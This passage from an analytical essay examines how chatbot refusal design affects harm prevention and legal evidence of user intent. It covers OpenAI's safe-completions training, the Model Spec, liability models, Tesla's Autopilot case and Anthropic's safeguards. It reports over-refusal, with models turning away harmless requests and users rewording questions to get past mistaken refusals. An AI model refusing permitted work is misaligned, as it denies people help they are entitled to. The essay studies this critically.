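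Other people can act on a log only if they can see it. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats in the plaintiffs' filings sealed, but allowed narrow redactions for material such as weapons guidance. Her order will help the public judge the competing accounts, but it came almost ten months after the shooting.

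### Where weak barriers are worth having

Weak barriers are most promising against common harms by people who have something to lose. Many people who might ask a chatbot to undress a classmate in a photograph are probably acting casually or on impulse, and they have school places, jobs and reputations to protect. If 1,000 people were about to make such an image and a warning worked as well as in the image-sharing experiment, about 280 would stop. That is a substantial benefit for very little money. The other 720 would go ahead, so a company that can block the images should also block them.

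The same percentage would not be reassuring for biological weapons, because one success could be catastrophic and the people who ignored the warning would probably include the most determined. The threat of punishment can also do little to deter somebody who expects to die in an attack, or whose own government is paying for the work. Proof of such a person's intent prevents harm only if somebody uses it before the act, for example by closing linked accounts, warning a target or calling the police.

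For users who can be deterred, a company could make its refusals more effective by adding that repeated attempts may lead to human review and a ban. This would be a milder version of the warning about police tracing that did well in Prichard's experiment. The company would have to carry out the threat often enough for people to believe it, and it would have to recognise banned users when they came back.

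I would not use that message with someone who seems suicidal, because a person who fears a report may stop talking. An offer of help may work without the threat. In the experiment with 474 men, at most 47% of those who saw a message encouraging them to seek help tried to enter the site, compared with about 75% of those who saw no warning.

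## How the aim affects refusal design

A chatbot can decide whether to refuse based on why someone seems to be asking or on what the answer would let them do. Under an *intent-based* design, the model helps or declines depending on the user's stated or apparent purpose. Under an *output-based* design, it helps as much as it safely can but leaves out details that would make harm easier, whoever is asking. The choice affects how much harm a refusal prevents and what others can later prove about the user from the conversation log.

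Judging intent can lead a model to treat requests for the same information differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for exactly the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. The model answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded a little more suspicious. It therefore either gave out dangerous details or withheld harmless ones.

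### A question about bleach

Suppose a mother finds bleach next to another cleaner under her sink and asks a chatbot how household products can make toxic gas. She wants to know what to keep apart, but a poisoner might use the same words.

When a parent asks about the dangers of household cleaners, an intent-based model has to infer whether she is harmless. If it infers that she is, it answers everything she asks, but if it wrongly infers that she isn't, it declines, and she doesn't learn never to mix bleach with other cleaners. She'll probably explain that she has small children and ask again. If the model then answers, the log will contain a refusal, a new justification and an answer, just as it would if a poisoner had invented the children.

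An output-based model can give the mother and the poisoner the same reply. It would warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners, explain that the fumes can injure the lungs, and advise anyone who notices them to get to fresh air and call a poison centre. It would leave out amounts and other details that would help someone make the gas on purpose. This gives the mother the information she needs while telling the poisoner roughly what is already on the bottle's label.

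If the user then asks for amounts, the model can decline that part and explain why. Anyone who keeps pushing is asking for what the safeguard withholds, which a worried parent has little reason to do. The output-based design would therefore produce fewer refusals, but getting past one would be better evidence of a bad purpose, because fewer innocent people would have tried. Deciding which details to withhold is difficult because a chemistry teacher might reasonably want some of them.

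### How safe-completions training works

OpenAI introduced *safe-completions*, its mainly output-based method, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method builds on *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI had used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about its safety rules before answering. Each practice prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has written rules that separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Training then goes as follows:

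1. OpenAI attaches the relevant rules to a prompt. A reasoning model consults them and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters out the unsafe answers.
3. OpenAI trains the new model to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt, without the rules attached, so that it learns to apply them from memory.
4. The new model practises on its own. It writes answers, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

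Under deliberative alignment, the examples in the first three steps trained a model to either comply or refuse. For safe-completions, OpenAI added a third option, giving general guidance without operational detail, and wanted refusals to include a short reason and alternatives.

The larger change is in the scoring. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is one multiplied by the other:

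reward = safety × helpfulness

An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals in another way, for example through safe alternatives. These invented scores show how the formula would treat four replies to the mother's question:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts and a method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warning with one detail too many | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
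| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warning and first aid | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously dangerous answer gets zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets close to zero, so the formula also discourages the kind of reply that would be easiest to count in court.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing, which had depended on whether the user seemed to want advice for a crime. They now depend on "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. But one rule about intent remained. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to share even general information that it would give to someone else.

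### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, made two comparisons. The controlled one was between two versions of a model that differed only in whether OpenAI had used refusal training or safe-completions. The other was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers for safety and, if they were safe, for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

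In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, whose purpose is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness scores on malicious prompts rose by more than a point in the controlled comparison. The scale explains much of this increase, which makes it less alarming. A hard refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help with that" with advice about the danger.

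Human reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. They judged safety by their own standards and didn't see OpenAI's rules.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
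| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

These are good results for prevention, although they come from the company that built the method, and GPT-5's greater general ability could explain part of the gains in the second comparison. We can learn little from them about the evidentiary function, because the researchers graded answers to a fixed set of prompts and didn't follow what users did next, such as whether people who received safe-completions reworded their requests less often.

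### What has followed

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* combined the two designs. For dual-use information, the model was to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. It was not allowed to provide an exact recipe for an illegal drug, whatever reason the user gave. It also had to refuse anyone who revealed an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information to someone else.

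In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if the user hasn't suggested a plan to build one, but refuse if the user wants the figure in order to buy explosives. OpenAI reasoned that helping in the second case would be "an implicit endorsement" of the behaviour. It didn't argue that refusing would prevent misuse, and withholding the volume of a sphere would stop almost nobody, since the formula is taught in school.

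Researchers outside OpenAI have also moved towards judging outputs, though some want to keep refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses, then proposes a method that keeps the refusal boundary and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the response.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. The model should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

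The new version gives more prominence to the user's intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants. An earlier conversation about childproofing the kitchen could help the model understand what the mother with the bleach wants, but the same approach could lead it to misread a crime novelist.

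In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious flaw for dual-use requests, which are difficult almost by definition. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a rule in it is only weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

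Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and emphasises character more. A model that relies on character may handle an unusual request more sensibly. But if its decisions are less predictable, it is harder to prove that a user knew where the limit was.

### Refusals built for the record

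A designer who mainly wanted proof of intent would probably favour explicit refusals, such as "I can't help with that", because they are easy to log and a jury would understand them. These refusals also prevent some harm, because some people give up. But a bare refusal doesn't identify which part of the request was the problem, much as the signs in *Lee* didn't identify the electrified rail.

GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics prompt, reproduced in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gave clearer notice of the limits. It listed the details it wouldn't supply, explained that they could enable harmful use, and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A user who then extracted those details could hardly claim to have misunderstood, so an output-based refusal can be better evidence that the user knew the limits, as well as a better safeguard.

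Repeated warnings add less with each repetition. After two or three, there is little doubt that the user knew about the limit, so a tenth mainly proves that the user persisted. It also helps to prove that the company had reason to notice the problem, as with the more than 100 referrals in *Raine*. Later warnings probably also do less to reduce harm. The honeypot experiments tested warnings that people met on their way into a site, and someone who has already dismissed nine warnings may not read the tenth.

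Asking users about their purpose would make the record more informative. If a user falsely claims to be a nurse, the lie is strong evidence that he knew his real purpose was unacceptable. But asking can weaken the safeguard, because it suggests that some answers will work, and a misuser can supply one in a few words. The October 2025 Spec prohibited the model from asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model could still ask the mother which cleaners she had, since that would help it give better advice.

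OpenAI recognised elsewhere in the document that users can easily lie about themselves. In one example, a man describes his age and family and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

A logged acknowledgement would be the strongest evidence of notice. For example, the user might have to click a button that reads "I understand that this information is dangerous and I will not misuse it" before continuing. The click is closer to a landowner telling someone in person to leave than to a posted sign, because it shows that the message reached this user, or at least this account. It may also make an impulsive person pause. But if clicking releases the dangerous answer, the button delays a determined misuser by only about a second.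 Under comment l of the third *Restatement*, a court could still hold the company liable for releasing an answer that it could reasonably have withheld.

### When innocent users learn to rephrase

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that people who reword a refused request are different from people who don't. Over-refusal undermines that assumption. If a chatbot refuses a student's harmless biology question, the student will naturally reword it. If that works a few times, rewording becomes an ordinary part of using the chatbot. This is *innocent circumvention*, in which a user deliberately gets around a mistaken refusal.

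Researchers have measured over-refusal for several years. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, used safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Recent tests of biology safeguards use harder material. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, the system turned away 4.7% of benign requests. Yuan and colleagues' 620 biology prompts also include harmless ones that look dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions raised helpfulness on the full set by about half a point without reducing safety, but that average includes both harmless and dangerous prompts, so it doesn't give a rate of over-refusal.

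Harmless requests greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a chatbot that refuses only 4.7% of harmless requests can end up refusing mostly harmless ones. If a chatbot received 10,000 harmless biology questions of the kind in SecureBio's test and 100 dangerous ones, it would refuse about 470 of the harmless questions and 83 of the dangerous ones at the rates in that test. Only 15% of its refusals would involve a dangerous request. A student who asked 20 such harmless questions would have a 62% chance of being refused at least once, if the errors were independent. Questions about recipes or homework would presumably be refused far less often.

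The effect on evidence can be large. Take the earlier population of 100 misusers and 9,900 innocent users, and suppose that 80 of the misusers reword a refused request. These figures are invented:

| Innocent users who meet a mistaken refusal | Innocent users who reword (half of them) | Likelihood ratio of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 80 |
| 20% | 990 | 8 |

If over-refusal increases tenfold, rewording a refused request becomes one-tenth as strong as evidence of misuse, even though misusers behave the same as before. The ratio is for rewording, which is easier to observe than getting past a safeguard. A count of refusals and retries would be the same whether or not the user got past a safeguard, so somebody has to read the final answer to find out.

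Over-refusal may weaken prevention as well. People who often work around pointless refusals get better at it, and they may stop believing that a refusal means anything. A company that wanted its refusals to be good evidence would therefore have the same reason as its users to want them rare and accurate, since more refusals would make its log longer but less convincing.

### Users in crisis

Adam Raine's case suggests that a person who keeps asking about self-harm may be in danger rather than defiant. If a company treats every reworded message as defiance, the people in most danger will appear in its records as the most determined rule-breakers.

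The October 2025 Spec kept the rule against quitting conversations about mental health while barring the model from providing suicide methods. In a sample reply, the model declines, tells the user about people who can help, and offers to keep listening. For someone in crisis, this reply is very different from "I can't help with that", even though both withhold the same information.

A rule that looks only at the output isn't enough on its own when a user may be at risk of suicide. In another example from the Spec, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary item. Such a rule would allow the answer, because the name of a shop is harmless to almost everyone who asks for it. The Spec instead required the model to respond to the apparent danger and withhold the information, even though the user hadn't mentioned suicide. To do this, the model has to consider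 the user's state of mind.

The two aims also lead to different responses when the person keeps writing. Sending the same hotline message ten times gives the company ten records that it responded. A designer trying to prevent a death would take the third or fourth attempt as a sign that the message wasn't working and have the chatbot try something else, such as asking whether the person is safe right now or whether anyone is nearby. These questions wouldn't conflict with the Spec's ban on asking about intent, because they would be meant to find the right help, not to decide whether the user deserved an answer. OpenAI's newer guidance on context could make it easier to notice danger that builds up over weeks, if the company's models follow it.

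### When stated intent should count

A purely output-based chatbot would give a person who announced a plan to poison a flatmate the same answer as the mother with the bleach. Most people would find that disturbing, and there is a good statistical reason to treat the two differently. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about toxic cleaning products wants to hurt somebody. Of those who do, one in 20 admits it, while only one in 100,000 of the others writes something similar as a joke or for a story. An admission would then raise the chance that the user wants to hurt somebody from one in 10,000 to about one in three.

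An innocent explanation says much less about a user's intent than an admission of a harmful plan. People rarely lie to make themselves look dangerous, but someone planning harm has an obvious reason to invent a harmless purpose. If poisoners claim to be worried parents as often as real parents mention their children, the claim doesn't change the odds that the user is a poisoner. A chatbot can therefore sensibly give less help to someone who admits a harmful plan without giving more help with dangerous requests to someone who offers an innocent explanation it can't verify.

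Safe-completions training comes close to this, since OpenAI kept the rule about refusing people who announce harmful plans. But a user who is refused after admitting a plan can open a new conversation and leave the admission out. The rule protects the flatmate only if later conversations take the admission into account or a reviewer acts on it.

Ignoring innocent explanations also hurts honest users, because many of the explanations are true. If a licensed pyrotechnician asked GPT-5 for ignition figures, it would offer to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer. That is a small inconvenience if the manufacturer replies promptly, but a similar refusal is a bigger problem for a security researcher whose job is to examine the dangerous details. Vetted access suits such people better than a typed explanation, because the company can check who they are before it releases anything. It would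 also leave much clearer evidence if a vetted user broke the rules.

### The evidence about legal aims

The clearest link between refusal design and legal aims is in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec. Its three stated goals were to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's licence to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". This shows that legal risk was a consideration behind the document as a whole, but not that it motivated any particular refusal. A company can also reduce its legal risk by preventing injuries.

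The rule about refusing people who state an illicit purpose is a more specific clue, because OpenAI justified it as avoiding endorsement, not as withholding anything dangerous. But avoiding endorsement concerns the company's own conduct, which is different from collecting proof against the user. Mowshowitz also reports that the 2026 revision's explanation of its highest-ranking rules puts more emphasis on legal violations and less on preventing physical harm. He dislikes the change but finds most of the key elements still present.

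Other choices are hard to explain as attempts to build a legal record. OpenAI adopted a reward that discourages bare refusals and told its model not to question users about their purpose, which would leave the company with less of the evidence a litigator might want. Yuan and colleagues give safety and usefulness as their reasons for safe-completions.

OpenAI has since cited refusals and referrals in its defence against the lawsuits over ChatGPT. This shows that the record is useful to the company, but not that the company designed the refusals for that purpose. The claim that legal strategy shaped them is therefore an inference from who benefits. Internal documents could provide better evidence, for instance if they showed that, after learning a warning prevented nothing, a company kept it because its lawyers wanted a record that users had been warned.

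## How the aim affects safety engineering

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Workplace safety specialists call this ranking the *hierarchy of controls*. Suppose workers in a furniture factory strip paint with a toxic solvent. The best measure is to stop using the solvent, and the next best is to switch to a milder one. After that come engineering controls, such as a hood that draws off the fumes, and then administrative controls, such as signs, training and shift limits. Respirators and other protective equipment come last, because they depend on every worker wearing them properly every time.

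AI safeguards fit the first four levels fairly well:

| Level | In the factory | Around a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the solvent | Leave hazardous knowledge out of training, or don't release the model |
| Substitution | Use a milder solvent | Answer risky questions with a weaker model |
| Engineering controls | Fume hood | Classifiers that block answers, vetted access, account limits enforced by software |
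| Administrative controls | Signs and training | Warnings and terms of use |

A developer can remove documents about making pathogens more dangerous from a model's training data, and no prompt can extract what the model never learned. But the model may work out some of it from related science, and a user may paste in a missing document. Filtering therefore reduces the work left for the other levels but doesn't replace them. It also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

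The hierarchy of controls was developed to prevent accidents, and few workers try to get around a fume hood. A safeguard against deliberate misuse faces people who do try to get around it, so it can belong to a lower level than its name suggests. For example, a classifier that almost anyone can get past by rewording a request prevents little more misuse than a warning sign would.

The measures at the top of the table also produce the least evidence of a user's intent. Users can't extract hazardous knowledge that a model lacks, so the log shows only a question and an unhelpful answer. Refusals and warnings leave a clearer record. A developer would therefore prioritize measures at the top of the table if it mainly wanted to reduce harm, and those near the bottom if it mainly wanted proof of intent. Vetted access is the main exception, because it keeps most people away from the hazard and identifies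 those who are given access.

### A simple model of safety spending

How much a developer spends on prevention depends partly on how much of the harm it has to pay for. The following model illustrates this with an invented formula and figures.

A developer spends *s* on prevention, and a misuser then gets past its safeguards with probability 1/(1 + *s*). If that happens, the harm costs 100. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The developer bears a share λ (lambda) of the harm, from 0 to 1, and the rest falls on the user or the victim. The developer's expected cost is:

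s + 100λ / (1 + s)

Spending more raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected liability, which happens when 100λ/(1 + *s*)² equals 1. Rearranging gives:

1 + s = 10√λ

| Developer's share of the harm (λ) | Spending on prevention | Probability of circumvention | Developer's expected cost | Total social cost |
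|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20% | 9 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 51 |

Total social cost is the developer's spending plus all the expected harm, whoever bears it. As the developer's share of the harm falls, its own cost drops from 19 to 3, while total social cost rises from 19 to 51. At a share of 0.01 or less, the developer spends nothing. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want anyone to get hurt. At a share of 0.25, for example, raising its spending from 4 to 9 would prevent 10 of expected harm, but the developer would spend 5 more to save itself only 2.5.

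A record of users' intent matters in this model if it reduces λ. A developer that bore the whole loss would pay up to 10 for a record that cut its share to a quarter, because its expected cost would fall from 19 to 9. If the record cost 1, the developer would save 9 overall, but total social cost would rise from 19 to 25. Courts may not reduce the developer's share, because under California's misuse defence even deliberate misuse doesn't excuse a maker that should have foreseen it.

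Shifting a small share of the loss away from the developer does little damage. If the developer escaped a fifth of the loss because users were at fault, total cost would rise only from 19 to about 19.1. The problem arises when a developer can shift nearly all of the loss.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, users' behaviour is fixed, but real users may take more care when they bear some of the loss. A business that builds an app on someone else's chatbot can leave the filters on and watch for abuse. It would have less reason to do so if the chatbot's developer paid for the whole loss. A sensible rule would leave some of the loss with anyone who could easily have prevented part of it.

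This works less well for misusers who have no money. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability gives people too little reason to take care if they can't pay for the harm they might cause, or if their victims are unlikely to sue. Regulation can fill that gap, but regulators often know less than companies about the risks and the cost of reducing them. Shavell concluded that societies often need both liability and regulation.

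His point applies to developers too. A company with assets of 50 that might cause harm of 100 has an effective λ of at most 0.5, even if the law makes it fully liable. No AI company could pay for the harm from a large enough catastrophe.

Concern for its reputation gives a developer more reason to prevent misuse. If any serious circumvention also cost the developer with a share of 0.04 another 10 in lost customers, its loss from each one would rise from 4 to 14. It would then spend about 2.7 on prevention, and the probability of circumvention would fall from 50% to about 27%. A regulator who could fine the company or halt its sales would have a similar effect. Customers and regulators can both reject the argument that the user's intent excuses the company.

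### A liability shield in return for standards

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would deliberately reduce developers' liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following bargain:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that set safety and security standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them and apply for certification. The body then audits the developer every year.
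3. People harmed by someone's misuse of a certified developer's model can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and product liability.
4. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, which removes the protection from every developer that body certified.

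Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models, and under statutes such as consumer protection laws.

Ball has several reasons for preferring this to ordinary lawsuits. American law doesn't make telephone companies pay for fraud committed over the phone, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity. He also thinks foreseeability can't limit liability for a technology that imitates intelligence, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller firm had carelessly deployed that company's model. And he says only about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

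The foreseeability argument is good. A company that can foresee nearly every kind of misuse has almost no misuse defence, and juries might then hold it responsible for more than its safeguards could have prevented. Too much liability is also wasteful in the cost model. If the developer had to pay four times the harm, it would spend 19 to reduce the probability of circumvention to 5%, and total social cost would be 24, the same as when it paid a quarter of the harm.

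The comparison with telephones is less convincing because a chatbot may write a fraudster's words, not just carry them as a telephone company does, and the company running it can screen the answer before anyone reads it. Ball partly accepts this, since he lists resisting jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for.

The main objection is that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than its certificate required. If the standard required spending of 9, the result would match full liability, with a 10% probability of circumvention and a total cost of 19. If it required only 4, the probability would rise to 20% and the total cost to 24, and no lawsuit would push the developer to spend more unless its conduct was extremely bad. Standards might also come to favour whatever auditors can check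 most easily. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a company logs refusals and bans circumvention in its terms, but measuring how much harm the safeguards prevent takes experiments. A company could therefore meet a weak standard by keeping good records of misuse while doing little to prevent it.

Even under a strict standard, victims would still face an expected loss of 10, which they would have to recover from misusers who often can't pay.

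Ball replies that the bargain has its own penalties. Developers would avoid a lax private body because a careless rival certified by the same body could cause them all to lose their protection. Lawmakers could eventually judge each body by results, such as the number of injuries involving the models it certified. They could also deny full protection for the worst incidents, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage. In a milder version, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

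Judging the private bodies by results would answer the objection best, because records of users' intent wouldn't improve those results. The threat to revoke a body's licence seems weaker, since revocation would usually come after a major harm, and a commission might hesitate to strip several leading developers of protection over one careless company. Ball himself calls it a blunt instrument. The milder version is also fairer to victims than a complete shield, because they could show that a certified safeguard had failed in practice.

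### Tesla's attention checks

Carmakers have faced a similar problem for longer. Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car within its lane and adjust its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla therefore needed a way to check that drivers were paying attention.

For years, Tesla's Autopilot used the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel to judge whether the driver was paying attention, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. If a driver seemed inattentive, the car gave audible warnings. A driver who ignored them received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into Park and back into Drive. The manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

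Two federal agencies found weaknesses in this arrangement. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattention. It sent the recommendations to six companies, including Tesla, which did not respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand recalls, later examined 956 crashes and, according to InsideEVs, connected 13 deaths to misuse of the system.

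NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did much of the driving without making sure anybody was supervising it. Earlier, in 2022, the agency had said the evidence suggested that drivers in most of the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's alerts, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. Drivers could evidently comply with the alerts without being ready to prevent a crash.

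In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model that had any version of Autopilot. In its recall filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since it. That number doesn't show whether the recall helped, because it doesn't account for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

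### Twenty-three strikeouts

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that kind of road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

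The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart. He had one strikeout and five audible warnings on the final drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

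Tesla blamed McGee and had a good deal of evidence. He admitted he knew he was responsible for driving safely, and both sides agreed an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tesla also pointed to its warnings, including a message telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which appeared each time they switched on the steering feature. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

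Judge Beth Bloom accepted that McGee was at fault but did not accept that this settled the case. McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, and there was evidence that its design had made him complacent. She let the claim about warnings proceed partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025).

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal.

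The strikeouts were excellent evidence that McGee often drove inattentively, and equally good evidence that Tesla had this information and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on. OpenAI's count of referrals in Adam Raine's case is likewise evidence that the company had information that he was at risk and kept letting him use ChatGPT.

Punitive damages changed Tesla's incentives far more than its share of the blame did. If $42.6 million was 33% of the victims' losses, the whole loss was about $129 million. Tesla had to pay nearly twice that, so λ in the cost model would be about 1.9. But Autopilot had been implicated in over a dozen American deaths before any court made a significant finding of liability against the company. If only one in ten comparable crashes ended in such an award and the rest cost Tesla nothing, its average λ would be about 0.19. Ball can fairly cite this as evidence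 that lawsuits are a lottery. It also suggests that a carmaker could go years without paying much for a weak check.

Courts don't always let juries consider punitive damages. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case, finding that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met regulatory standards. Bloom reached a different result because she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have fixed it.

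The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the system and those who built it by absorbing the blame. The term only partly fits McGee, who could have braked at any moment and chose to press the accelerator and reach for his phone. Still, it is harder to stay alert in a car that does most of the driving, and Tesla's warnings left the driver to make up for that.

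Somebody who uses a chatbot to write a scam isn't in a moral crumple zone, because he chose the harmful purpose. A small firm that builds an illustration app on another company's model may be much closer to one, because it could lose its indemnity when a stranger gets past a filter that the firm didn't design and can't repair.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic's recent releases rely more on measures from the top of the hierarchy. In June 2026 it launched one model in two forms. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards sent requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less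 than 5% of sessions.

Sending a question to a weaker model substitutes a weaker answer for the stronger model's help, though the user may still learn something. It also produces less evidence of defiance than a refusal would, because a user who continues after getting an answer hasn't necessarily ignored anything.

Anthropic kept the two tiers in November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Vetting won't stop a dishonest employee of an approved organisation from misusing the model.

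Anthropic also added guardrails to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it brought them back in July, after a jailbreak technique had prompted American export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic couldn't have shifted the burden of the export controls onto users with evidence about their behavior, because even perfect proof that the jailbreakers had acted deliberately wouldn't have closed the gap in the safeguards.

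A month later, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. It cut blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The cost model leaves out the burden a safeguard places on honest users, which was apparently large here. Whether the change weakened prevention depends on which blocks Anthropic removed. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 blocked requests were harmless, and all 850 removed blocks were among those 900. The 100 harmful requests would still be blocked, and two-thirds of the remaining blocks would be correct. The 85% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

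Anthropic's most costly safeguard is withholding a model from release. Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

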